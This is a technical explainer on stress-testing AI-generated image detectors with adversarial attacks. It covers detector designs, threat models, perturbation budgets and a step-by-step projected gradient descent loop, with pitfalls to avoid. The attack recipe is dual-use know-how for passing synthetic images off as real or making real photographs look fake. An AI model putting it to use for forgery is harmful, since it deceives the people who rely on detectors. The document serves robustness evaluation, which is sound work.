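# Testing AI-generated image detectors against gradient-based evasion attacks

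## What image detectors do and what it means to evade them

An AI-generated image detector estimates the probability that a generative model made a given image. Published detectors often reach near-perfect results on unaltered images. But most of them are neural networks, and researchers have known since 2013 that a very small change to a neural network's input, in the right direction, can flip its output. An attacker who can compute that direction for a detector can often change its verdict from "AI-generated" to "real" with an edit nobody would notice. Testing a detector against such attacks is separate from measuring its accuracy, and it is harder because a detector can score well either because it is robust or because the attack was weak.

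### From pixels to a verdict

A detector takes an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), which makes 196,608 values, each between 0 and 1. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of images built to fool detectors, defines a detector as a function f that maps such a list x to a detector score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the image is more likely AI-generated. The detector labels the image "AI-generated" if f(x) is at least a threshold τ, and "real" otherwise.

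A detector can usually score AI-generated images higher than real ones and still misclassify many images because its threshold is in the wrong place. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, ran a detector on resized and compressed images from twelve generators. Its AUROC, the probability that a random AI-generated image scores higher than a random real one, averaged 0.908. But its accuracy averaged 61.5%, not far above coin-flipping, because the threshold of 0.5 was wrong for these images.

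### The main designs

The simplest design is an ordinary image classifier. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image), on 720,000 images, half of them real and half generated by ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). They randomly blurred and JPEG-compressed many of the images during training. The detector also worked, to varying degrees, on images from ten generators absent from its training data.

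Corvi and colleagues used a variant of that network that does not shrink the image in its first layer, because generators leave faint traces, largely in the finest detail, that any resampling can erase. They also trained a version on images from Latent Diffusion, a diffusion model, meaning that it makes a picture by removing noise step by step. This version reached an AUROC of 0.999 on Latent Diffusion images but only 0.742 on images from DALL·E 2, whose traces are different.

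Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, explained why detectors trained on GAN images perform so badly on diffusion images. In their test, Wang's detector correctly classified 99.6% of real images but only about 3% of latent-diffusion images. It had learned to detect the GAN pattern and labeled any image without it "real". Their own detector, UnivFD, avoids this problem by not training the features. It uses CLIP, a large network already trained to match pictures with captions, to turn each image into 768 numbers. Ojha and colleagues kept CLIP frozen and trained only a single linear layer on top.

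*Leveraging Representations from Intermediate Encoder-blocks for Synthetic Image Detection* (Koutlis and Papadopoulos, 2024) presents RINE, which also keeps CLIP frozen. RINE adds the output of CLIP's intermediate blocks, on the reasoning that the last layer mostly encodes what a picture shows while earlier ones hold the fine detail. *Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World* (Cavia, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024) presents LaDeDa, which ignores what the picture shows almost entirely. It scores every patch of 9 by 9 pixels separately and averages the results.

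*DRCT* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) mainly introduces a method for training detectors. It is based on the idea that a classifier that can recognise generated images closely resembling real ones should also recognise easier ones. Chen, Zeng and colleagues create these hard cases by passing real photographs through a diffusion model, which returns near-copies containing the model's traces. They then train the detector to distinguish the photographs from the copies. They released versions built on CLIP and on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network.

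Other detectors use reconstruction more directly. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, pass an image through the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model, the part that compresses and restores a picture, and measure how much the image changes. Generated images change less than real ones, so the method needs only a threshold on the error and no training. *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2023) describes a related method that reconstructs the image with a full diffusion model and bases detection on the error. An attack on either kind of detector must also account for the reconstruction step.

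A downloaded detector may fail on a tester's images even without an attack, and attacking a detector that already fails proves nothing about evasion. On the clean images used to build RAID, the published version of Wang's detector had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance, and LaDeDa had 0.45. After Eddoubi and colleagues retrained the two detectors on similar data, their AUROCs rose to 0.99 and 0.84.

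### Gradients and adversarial images

Each of these designs uses a long chain of arithmetic to turn pixel values into a score. Raising one pixel value by a tiny amount changes the score by a tiny amount, and the change in the score divided by the change in the pixel value is the slope for that value. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each of the 196,608 pixel values. Backpropagation, the procedure engineers also use to train networks, computes the whole list in one backward pass, without changing the values one at a time.

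The sign of each slope gives the attacker an instruction. Where the slope is positive, lowering the pixel value lowers the score. Where it is negative, raising the value does so. Write g₁, g₂ and so on for the slopes, and δ₁, δ₂ and so on for the changes to the pixel values. For small changes,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … 

If no pixel value may change by more than ε, then under this approximation the score falls most when every value moves by the full ε in the direction opposite to the sign of its slope. The score then drops by ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values.

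Some made-up but plausible numbers show why this works so well. Suppose every slope has a size of 0.0001, so moving one pixel value from 0 to 1 would shift the score by 0.0001. Let ε be 8/255, about 0.03. Random noise of that strength raises the score through some pixel values and lowers it through others, so the effects nearly cancel and the score typically shifts by around 0.001. If each pixel value instead changes by the same amount in the direction that lowers the score, all 196,608 effects add up, and the predicted drop is about 0.62.

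*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the sign rule as the "fast gradient sign method" and hypothesised that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear to resist this kind of adding up. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had already reported that a hardly perceptible change, found by maximising a network's prediction error, could make the network misclassify an image. It also reported that the same change could fool a different network trained on different data, so keeping a detector secret may not protect it.

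An adversarial image is an image that someone has altered within a set limit so that a detector gives the wrong verdict. Without the limit, replacing the image with an unrelated real photograph would count as evasion. The alteration can also make a real photograph score as AI-generated. The gradient changes as the image changes, so a straight-line estimate of the detector's score soon becomes inaccurate. Stronger attacks therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

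### Ordinary damage and deliberate attack

Detector papers often use the word "robust" to mean that a detector still works after compression, resizing, blurring and the other things that happen to pictures online, rather than that it resists deliberate evasion. Such ordinary changes are a real problem too. LaDeDa reached a mean average precision (another ranking measure, with 100% as perfect) of 98.9% on standard benchmarks. On images that Cavia and colleagues collected from Reddit, X and Facebook, it reached 93.7%, even after they had trained it on social-media images.

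The largest recent test of this kind is a competition, described in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026). Its dataset contains 108,750 real images and 185,750 generated ones from 42 generators. Half of the validation and test images went through one to five transformations, chosen at random from 36 types and applied in sequence. The winning team's AUROC was 0.9974 on clean images and 0.9723 on distorted ones. The ninth-placed team scored almost as well on clean images, at 0.9953, but fell to 0.8336 on distorted ones. Clean performance is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will cope with distortion. The winners had trained on heavily distorted images, which suggests that detectors can largely gain this sort of robustness through training.

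One of the 36 transformations is labelled "adversarial", but it is an attack for erasing watermarks. The organisers also used their own detectors to find the hardest types of distortion, but every team faced the same distorted images, and nobody tailored them to a particular entry's gradients. A high ranking is therefore good evidence that a detector can handle compression and blur, but hardly any evidence that it can withstand an attacker.

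Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, tested four detectors (Corvi, UnivFD and two versions of DRCT) against both image processing and an adversarial attack. The average AUROC was 0.875 on clean images and 0.666 after severe processing (blur, shrinking to half size, harsh JPEG compression and added noise). It fell to roughly zero under an attack that changed no pixel value by more than 8/255 and was computed without using the gradients of the detector under test.

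Processing destroys evidence, so it tends to push a detector towards guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC of zero is much stranger. It means that nearly every AI-generated image scores below nearly every real one, so the detector still separates the two groups but has them the wrong way round. Random damage is very unlikely to do that, for the same reason that random noise barely moved the score in the example above. Processing also doesn't reliably undo an attack. When Mavali and colleagues applied the severe processing to the attacked images, the average AUROC recovered only to 0.282.

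### The 2020 attacks

*Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) showed the gap between the two kinds of robustness by attacking Wang's detector. The detector was robust by the ordinary standard, with an AUROC of 0.97 on the images that Wang and colleagues had released and above 0.94 after compression and blurring. The table gives Carlini and Farid's best-known results. The starting values differ slightly because the test images differ.

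| What the attacker changes | Access to the detector | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest bit of each pixel | Full | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| A noise patch covering 1% of the image | Full | 0.966 | 0.085 |
| An input to the image generator | Full | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Lowest bits, computed on another detector | None | 0.96 | 0.22 |

Flipping the lowest bit changes a pixel value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. Carlini and Farid's initial attack made changes so small that saving the picture as a PNG file rounded them away, so they redesigned it to make only changes that a file could store. Flipping the lowest bit in 1% of the pixels got half of the fake images past the detector, and flipping it in 4% got 89.7% of them past.

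The patch attack adds a visible square of noise, 24 pixels on a side, and the same square works on many images. For the generator attack, Carlini and Farid searched for a single setting of StyleGAN, a face generator, that makes its output score as real. The faces come out slightly different but just as photorealistic. Neither attack keeps every pixel close to its original value, so neither provides much evidence for or against a claim about small pixel changes.

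For the attack without access to Wang's detector, they trained a smaller detector of their own and used it to compute the lowest-bit changes. Their detector was mediocre, with an AUROC of 0.85, but the images that fooled it still reduced the performance of Wang's detector to well below chance.

Making real images register as "fake" was harder than the reverse. Flipping half of them required changing just under 7% of the pixels, compared with 1% for fake images. Carlini and Farid found this somewhat surprising. The later finding by Ojha and colleagues probably explains the difference. If the detector labels an image "real" whenever the GAN pattern is missing, disrupting that pattern should be easier than creating it.

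Wang's detector was also unusually fragile for a neural network. An attacker needs a distortion more than sixteen times larger to reduce an ordinary object classifier with the same architecture to chance. When Carlini and Farid averaged the changes that fooled the detector, they saw a regular grid aligned with the 8-by-8 blocks of JPEG compression. They suspected but had not confirmed that the training data contained a compression artefact and that the detector had learned to rely on it. A similar attack also worked on a detector by Frank and colleagues, which relies on frequency patterns, cutting the share of ProGAN images it caught from 99% to 0%.

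Carlini and Farid believed that a real forger would not be limited to invisible changes. If a detector catches 90% of fakes, someone who needs any convincing portrait can keep uploading different ones and will need about ten tries on average. They defended testing only tiny changes by arguing that this limit severely handicaps the attacker, so a detector that fails even then is likely to do worse against someone with more freedom.

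## Stating the claim: what the attacker knows and how much may change

The claim "this detector is robust" cannot be tested until it specifies what the attacker knows and how much they may change the image. Otherwise, a developer whose detector fails a test can object that no forger would post such a noisy picture, or that the tester used gradients when the weights are secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) asks developers to prevent such disputes by stating a threat model in advance, covering the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It argues that without one, a claim of robustness is usually either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify.

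The threat model for an image detector has to specify what the attacker knows about the detector, which images the attacker alters, how much the pixel values may change, and what happens to the image before it reaches the detector.

### What the attacker can see

The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack "white-box" if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A gradient attack needs only the weights and the code that prepares images for the network, and anyone who downloads a published detector has both. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the internals but may be able to submit images and read the answers. NIST uses "gray-box" for everything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

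"Black-box" is too vague for a robustness claim. An attacker who receives a score for each image can estimate the gradient by making small changes and measuring how the score responds. If the detector returns only "real" or "AI-generated", this takes many more queries. An attacker with no access at all has to compute the changes on other detectors and hope that they also fool the target. Four of the five black-box methods that Mavali and colleagues ran never queried the target, while the fifth used up to 500 queries per attack.

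In tests by Eddoubi and colleagues, the result depended heavily on which detectors they used to compute the attack. They attacked their retrained version of Wang's detector, which had a clean AUROC of 0.99, and changed no pixel value by more than 8/255. The AUROC fell to 0.00 when they used the detector's own gradients and to 0.45 when they computed the attack on the six other detectors in their pool together, but only to 0.96 when they used the CLIP version of DRCT alone. A developer who had run only the last test could truthfully report that the detector withstood a black-box attack.

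Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything. A detector that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands weaker ones, but the reverse doesn't hold. They allow a defender to keep a secret, such as a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A detector's weights are a poor secret by that standard, because an attack on the old detector may still work on a newly trained replacement.

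*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which demonstrated attacks on seven defences, sets a lower minimum. The attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to send queries. The paper also rejects artificial limits on computing power. If one detector takes one second to fool and another takes ten, the second is slower to attack but no more robust.

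A developer can legitimately make a narrower claim if they state its limits. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026), which presents a new detector, restricts its claims to the attacks and types of image damage it tested. It explicitly excludes white-box attacks and attacks optimised against the detector itself, so readers know that the paper offers no evidence about how the detector would perform if its weights leaked.

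### Which images the attacker alters

An attacker's most obvious goal is to make an AI-generated image pass as real, and *Ghosts Beneath Textures* considers only this goal. An attacker might also want a real photograph to score as AI-generated. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) warns that wrong verdicts from public detectors can discredit real photographs. Such verdicts add to the "liar's dividend", where general distrust of images makes it easier to dismiss authentic evidence.

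The same paper describes a picture that drew suspicion without any adversarial attack. An American political commentator used an upscaling tool to enlarge a picture of the aftermath of Hamas's 7 October attack on Israel, then posted it. The tool made the picture look synthetic, and people online accused the commentator of sharing an AI-generated fake.

Eddoubi and colleagues altered 4,800 real and 19,200 AI-generated images, and Mavali and colleagues also attacked both classes. Altering real images too affects the AUROC as well as the realism of the test. Suppose that every real image scores 0.2, every AI-generated one scores 0.8, and an attack can shift any score by 0.4. If the attacker alters only the AI-generated images, their scores fall to 0.4, still above the real ones, and the AUROC stays at 1. If the attacker also alters the real images, with the same detector and attack strength,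 the real images' scores rise to 0.6 and the AUROC drops to 0. Carlini and Farid altered only AI-generated images when they reached an AUROC of 0.22 without access to Wang's detector, so that figure isn't comparable with those from RAID.

Reporting accuracy separately for real and AI-generated images can also show effects that are lost in a single figure. Mavali and colleagues attacked HIVE, a commercial detector, using a set of high-resolution images. When they raised the budget from 4/255 to 8/255, HIVE's accuracy on the attacked AI-generated images rose from 72% to 82%, but its accuracy on the attacked real images fell from 82% to 69.4%. A test limited to AI-generated images would therefore have made the attack look weaker at the larger budget. Mavali and colleagues think strong noise resembles a synthetic trait in high-resolution images.

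### Norms and budgets

A norm turns the changes to all the pixel values into one number. Take a grey image with three pixels, and two ways of altering it:

- Change A is (+0.03, −0.03, +0.03).
- Change B is (+0.05, 0, 0).

The ℓ∞ norm ("ell-infinity") is the largest single change, ignoring its sign:

‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, |δ₃|)

This gives 0.03 for A and 0.05 for B. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original and the altered image:

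‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₃²)

This gives about 0.052 for A and 0.05 for B. So A is the larger change in the ℓ2 norm, although B is larger in the ℓ∞ norm. A claim that gives a limit is therefore incomplete unless it names the norm.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also describe the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many pixels changed. It suits attacks that flip the lowest bit in as few pixels as possible. They consider none of these norms a perfect measure of what people see.

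An ℓ2 limit is hard to interpret without the image size. In a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, moving all 196,608 values by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 norm of about 13.9. An ℓ2 limit of 1.5 would allow a change of only 0.0034 per value if the attacker spread it evenly, less than one grey level. But the same limit would also let the attacker change two values from fully dark to fully bright.

An attack meant to refute the claim must also be measured in the claim's norm. Carlini and colleagues explain that if a developer claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that exceeds this limit hasn't broken the defence, even if it stays within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1. It may still show that the defence is of little practical use.

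Eddoubi et al. and Mavali et al. both use the ℓ∞ norm, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to the budget ε. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write budgets as fractions of 255.

| Budget | As a decimal | Grey levels | What a stored value of 128 can become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.0157 | 4 | 124 to 132 |
| 8/255 | 0.0314 | 8 | 120 to 136 |
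| 16/255 | 0.0627 | 16 | 112 to 144 |
| 32/255 | 0.1255 | 32 | 96 to 160 |

Some papers use a 0-to-255 pixel scale and write a budget of 8/255 as 8, so a claim should also state its scale.

### What survives in a PNG file

An attack program works with decimals, but an 8-bit PNG file can't store them. Saving the image multiplies each value by 255 and rounds it to the nearest whole number. This moves a value by at most half a grey level, a sixteenth of a budget of 8/255. If the original came from an 8-bit file, a value that the attack has pushed to the edge of that budget is already a whole number of grey levels, so rounding doesn't change it, and rounding can't push any other value past the edge.

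Rounding to whole grey levels can erase much smaller changes completely. The first attack by Carlini and Farid needed an ℓ2 change of only 0.02 to get half of the fake images past Wang's detector. Spread evenly over their images of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about a hundredth of a grey level per value, so rounding restores the original image.

Rounding hardly affects the results at the budgets in RAID. Eddoubi and colleagues tested nine detectors on the unrounded images and again on the saved PNG files, at budgets of 8, 16 and 32/255, and the AUROC never differed by more than 0.01. Testing the saved file is still safer because an attacker has to deliver a file.

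### What the budgets do to a picture

A budget limits each pixel value separately and doesn't directly measure how different the picture looks, so researchers usually add two other measures. SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions, and identical images score 1. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal responses. Identical images have an LPIPS score of 0, and higher scores mean a greater difference.

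For the images in RAID, Eddoubi and colleagues report a mean LPIPS of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. The corresponding mean SSIM values are 0.85, 0.63 and 0.47. They decline to call any of these changes imperceptible, because a low LPIPS means only that the measured distortion is low. Distortion also varies a lot between images. At 8/255, the standard deviation of LPIPS is 0.07, nearly as large as the mean.

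*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) helps interpret such numbers, although it attacks a different kind of model. Its attack at 8/255 had a mean LPIPS of 0.067. Saving the same images as nearly lossless JPEGs gave 0.006, while trimming two pixels and resizing gave 0.074, so a harmless crop can score worse than an attack. The attack was visible on close inspection in a minority of images.

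LPIPS follows human judgement fairly well. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared several measures with people's ability to notice adversarial changes. LPIPS based on AlexNet, an older image classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with human perception, the highest of the measures tested. LPIPS based on other networks had lower correlations, so a report that quotes LPIPS should name the network used.

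*On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) tested how visible such changes are by having 36 people compare 31 pairs of original and attacked images. They scored a pair 1 if they saw no difference, 2 if they saw one that didn't annoy them, and 3 if they saw one that did. The average was below 2 for budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and above 2.5 for 16/255 and 32/255. These attacks targeted software that locates people's limbs, and noise from an attack on a detector may look different. The viewers also saw the original beside the altered copy, which someone scrolling past a fake would not.

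Attacks with the same budget can also differ in how much they degrade an image's appearance. Mavali and colleagues kept the budget at 8/255 and measured a mean LPIPS of 0.093 for PGD, which repeats small steps along the gradient, and 0.053 for the query-based attack. The mean was 0.161 for an attack that randomly transforms the image at each step to help the changes carry over to other detectors.

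### The dispute over large budgets

Mavali and colleagues criticise RAID for using large budgets. They argue that the resulting images look too poor to be stealthy, and that RAID doesn't examine what an attacker gains in exchange for the lost quality. In their own tests at 4, 8 and 16/255, quality fell markedly as the budget grew, while most attacks became only a little more successful. They conclude that the attack method matters more than the budget. (Jonas Ricker and Asja Fischer are authors of both papers.)

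The revised version of RAID partly answers this criticism by reporting LPIPS and SSIM for each budget, but its results mostly support it. When Eddoubi and colleagues attacked each detector using the other six as surrogates, PGD reduced AUROC from its clean value by an average of 70.6% at 8/255, 81.7% at 16/255 and 88.7% at 32/255. Over the same range, LPIPS more than quadrupled. The Common Weakness Attack, which is designed to transfer between models, reduced AUROC by 85.7% at 8/255, more than PGD did at 16/255.

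But some detectors are much more sensitive to the budget than the averages suggest. Under the same PGD attack, the AUROC of Wang's retrained detector fell from 0.45 at 8/255 to 0.26 at 16/255 and 0.04 at 32/255. A tester who stopped at 8/255 would have missed this decline.

Eddoubi and colleagues defend the large budgets as a worst-case screen. They consider 8/255 suitable for white-box tests but less relevant to transfer attacks, which typically need larger perturbations, and recommend reporting results at 16/255 and 32/255. In their view, a detector that fails this screen is not robust, but one that passes may still fail against a stronger attack. A forgery with visible noise may still pass as real, since many real photographs are grainy. Random noise within the same limits harms detector performance far less, so poor picture quality alone doesn't explain the attacks' effect.

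Failing the screen at a large budget refutes only claims that cover that budget. Every image within 8/255 of the original is also within 32/255 of it, so a detector that withstands all changes of up to 32/255 must also withstand the smaller ones. But a detector that fails at 32/255 might still withstand changes of up to 8/255. It is therefore sensible to report results at 8/255 alongside the two larger budgets, which RAID's data make possible.

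### From the attacker's file to the detector

A website may compress or resize an attacked image before the detector classifies it. Mavali and colleagues include this processing in their threat model because it is common online. Eddoubi and colleagues leave it out of their main tests because they want to test the worst case for the detector. Either choice is reasonable, but if a detector withstands the attack only when the images are compressed afterward, the claim of robustness must be limited to that condition.

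A detector may also discard some of the attacker's changes when it prepares the image. RAID's images are 256 by 256 pixels, and four of the seven detectors used to build it first crop them to the central 224 by 224, which discards about 23% of the pixels the attacker altered. The claim should therefore apply the budget to the image the attacker submits, and the test should include every step from that image to the detector's score.

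A complete claim, with an invented result, might read:

> This detector's AUROC on RAID's clean 256-by-256 set stays at or above 0.90 against any attacker who has its code and weights and may change each pixel value of the real and AI-generated images by at most 8/255 (ℓ∞ norm, values from 0 to 1). The claim assumes that the altered images reach the detector as 8-bit PNG files with no further processing.

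## Setting up projected gradient descent against a detector

A developer's claim that a detector withstands every attacker who has its code and weights covers every image within the perturbation budget. There are too many of these images to check, because at a budget of 8/255, most of the 196,608 values in a 256-by-256 colour image can take 17 levels. Testers therefore search for an image that fools the detector, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps along the gradient and returns the image to within the budget after each one.

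Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) did much to establish PGD's reputation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They conjectured that attackers who rely on gradients alone won't find images that raise a network's error much more than PGD's do. Their evidence came from networks that recognise handwritten digits and small photographs of objects, so it may not apply to detectors.

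A tester can also get PGD's settings wrong. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) retested more than 50 published classifiers with a fixed set of attacks. All but one were less accurate under attack than the original papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10%. Croce and Hein list badly tuned attack settings as a frequent cause of such overestimates.

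### The problem PGD solves

Let x be the original image, δ the list of changes to its pixel values, and y the true label, which is 1 for an AI-generated image and 0 for a real one. Eddoubi and colleagues state the attacker's problem in this form, with the limit on valid pixel values applied in their algorithm:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y)

subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

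The loss L measures how wrong the detector is. Engineers train a detector by changing its weights to lower L, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise L.

The usual loss is cross-entropy. For an AI-generated image it equals −log f, and for a real image it equals −log(1 − f). If the detector gives an AI-generated image a score of 0.95, the loss is about 0.05. If the score falls to 0.04, the loss rises to about 3.2. (The method has "descent" in its name because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

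### The loop, line by line

1. **Start.** Set every change δᵢ to zero, or draw each one at random between −ε and ε.
2. **Loss.** Run the detector on x + δ and compute L(f(x + δ), y).
3. **Gradient.** Use backpropagation to compute g, the slope of the loss for each pixel value.
4. **Signed step.** Replace δ with δ + α · sign(g), where α is the step size.
5. **Projection.** Set any change above ε to ε, and any change below −ε to −ε.
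6. **Clipping.** Set any value of x + δ below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, then recompute δ.
7. **Repeat** lines 2 to 6 until the attack has run K iterations, then return x + δ.

Eddoubi and colleagues start from a perturbation of zero. *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attacks, describes PGD with a random start and lets the user switch it on or off. A random start can push pixel values below black or above white, so the code should also clip them before computing the first gradient.

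The next table follows three pixel values through five iterations, in grey levels from 0 to 255, with a step size of 2 and a budget of 8. The gradient points upward for the first two values in every iteration. For the last value, it points upward in every iteration except the third, when it points downward.

| Original value | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
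| 100, always up | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 108 |
| 252, always up | 254 | 255 | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| 100, one reversal | 102 | 104 | 102 | 104 | 106 |

In the top row, the fifth step takes the value to 110 and the projection brings it back to 108. In the middle row, the value is capped at white well before it reaches the edge of the budget. In the bottom row, two steps are lost to the reversal, and the value hasn't reached the edge of the budget after five iterations.

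Clipping pixel values to between 0 and 1 after projection can't make the perturbation exceed its budget. The original values are already in that range, so clipping an out-of-range value always moves it closer to the original.

### Why the step keeps only the sign

The signed step keeps only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value, so a value with a large slope moves as far as one with a small slope. For a linear detector, this is the best possible step under an ℓ∞ limit.

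A linear detector multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, plus a constant b. The total is the logit:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The sigmoid function then turns the logit z into a detector score f = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 3 gives 0.95 and a logit of −3 gives 0.05.

Changing the image by δ changes the logit by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. Each term contains only one of the changes, so an attacker who wants to lower the logit can choose each change separately. Since δᵢ must lie between −ε and ε, the lowest possible value of wᵢδᵢ is −ε|wᵢ|. The attacker gets it by setting

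δᵢ = −ε · sign(wᵢ)

The largest possible drop in the logit is the sum of these terms, ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). If m is the average absolute value of the weights, this sum equals εmn, which is the expression *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives in the same argument.

Suppose a linear detector reads all 196,608 values of an image with an average weight size of 0.001. At a budget of 8/255, the logit can shift by

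(8/255) × 0.001 × 196,608 ≈ 6.2

An AI-generated image that starts with a logit of 3 ends at about −3.2. With a step size of 2/255, PGD gets there in four steps:

| Steps taken | Change to each value | Logit | Detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 2/255 | 1.46 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 4/255 | −0.08 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 6/255 | −1.63 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 8/255 | −3.17 | 0.04 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the image already passes as real after two steps. A fifth step changes nothing because the projection undoes it. (The numbers assume that no pixel value starts so close to black or white that clipping stops it.)

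Under an ℓ∞ limit, moving each value in proportion to its slope would lower the logit less than the signed step does. Take two pixel values with weights of 0.003 and 0.001. The signed step moves both by ε and lowers the logit by 0.004ε. A proportional step that moves the first value by ε can move the second by only a third of ε, which lowers the logit by about 0.0033ε. Under an ℓ2 limit the proportional step would be better, so a tester who changes the norm must also change the step. Mądry and colleagues add that using the sign makes the step size simpler to choose. Every value with a non-zero slope moves by exactly α, whatever the size of the gradient.

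The linear case also covers logistic regression, a real type of classifier. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports a test on a logistic regression model that classifies handwritten digits as 3s or 7s. A single signed step raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though with a budget of 0.25, about eight times 8/255.

The main image detectors are all nonlinear in the pixel values, so a pixel value that should go up in the first iteration may need to go down in the fifth.

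Mądry and colleagues compared one-step and multi-step attacks on an object classifier that was 95.2% accurate on clean images. One signed step of 8/255 cut its accuracy to 32.7%, while seven steps of 2/255 within the same budget cut it to 4.1%. They also trained a similar network on images from the one-step attack. It was 95.1% accurate against that attack and 0.0% accurate against PGD, so testing it with only one step would have missed its vulnerability.

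A tester can also use the linear detector to check the attack code, by building one with known weights, running the attack on it and comparing the change in the logit with the value from the formula. If the two values differ on an image with no pixel values near black or white, the code probably has the wrong sign, the wrong budget or a faulty projection.

### One logit and two classes

Most published attack code is written for classifiers with many object classes. A detector has only two labels, which simplifies several of the usual setup choices and rules out a few.

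Many detectors produce a single logit. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that logit is f − y, so the chain rule gives

gradient of the loss = (f − y) × gradient of the logit

Raising the loss means lowering the logit for an AI-generated image, where y is 1 and f − y is negative, and raising the logit for a real image, where y is 0 and f − y is positive. Because f − y multiplies every slope by the same factor and the signed step ignores the size of that factor, a tester attacking one detector gets the same steps by maximising the cross-entropy or pushing the logit directly. The choice matters if the tester averages the loss over several detectors, or if f is so close to y that the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

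Some detectors produce two logits, one for "real" and one for "AI-generated". Their score depends only on the difference between these logits, so a tester can treat that difference as a single logit. Carlini and Wagner proposed a loss for object classifiers that subtracts the correct logit from the highest wrong one. With only two logits, this loss is the same difference, with its sign set by the true label.

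The difference of logits ratio (DLR), a newer loss from Croce and Hein, doesn't work on a two-class detector because it divides by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, and the detector has only two. The targeted version also needs a fourth logit. One of the four attacks in AutoAttack, also from Croce and Hein, uses the targeted version with nine target classes, so a tester can't run the standard set on a detector without replacing that attack.

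Attack software also usually offers an untargeted mode, which moves the image toward any wrong label, and a targeted mode, which moves it toward a chosen one. With two labels, only one is wrong. If f is the detector's predicted probability that an image is AI-generated, the untargeted attack on an AI-generated image maximises −log f, and an attack with the target "real" minimises −log(1 − f). Both lower f, and their signed steps are identical.

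Setting the target to "real" works for attacking a single AI-generated image. If a tester uses that target for a whole test set, the attack also makes the real photographs score as more real. The scores of both groups then move in the same direction, and the AUROC may hardly change even though the attack worked on every AI-generated image. When the test alters both classes, each image's target must be the opposite of its label.

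Label conventions cause a similar problem. Eddoubi and colleagues label AI-generated images 1, but a detector's code may label them 0. If the labels are reversed, the attack pushes every image towards the correct verdict, and the detector appears to perform better under attack than without it. A tester can rule this out by printing a few scores after the first iterations. The scores of AI-generated images should mostly fall, and those of real images should mostly rise.

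### Keeping the preparation steps inside the gradient

Before a detector's network sees an image, other code may resize it, crop it and normalise its values. Write π for all these steps together and N for the network, so that the detector score is N(π(x)). The attacker changes x, the image before preparation, so the loss in each iteration must be

L(N(π(x + δ)), y)

and backpropagation has to run through π as well as N. Eddoubi and colleagues do this in their algorithm, applying each detector's own preparation steps to the altered image in every iteration.

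Published detectors often prepare images with ordinary image-editing software, which works on whole-number pixel values and gives no gradients, so a tester has to rewrite those steps in a form that backpropagation can follow. The rewritten version should give nearly the same scores as the original on clean images, and the final test should use the original code. Eddoubi and colleagues could include only detectors that were differentiable from end to end.

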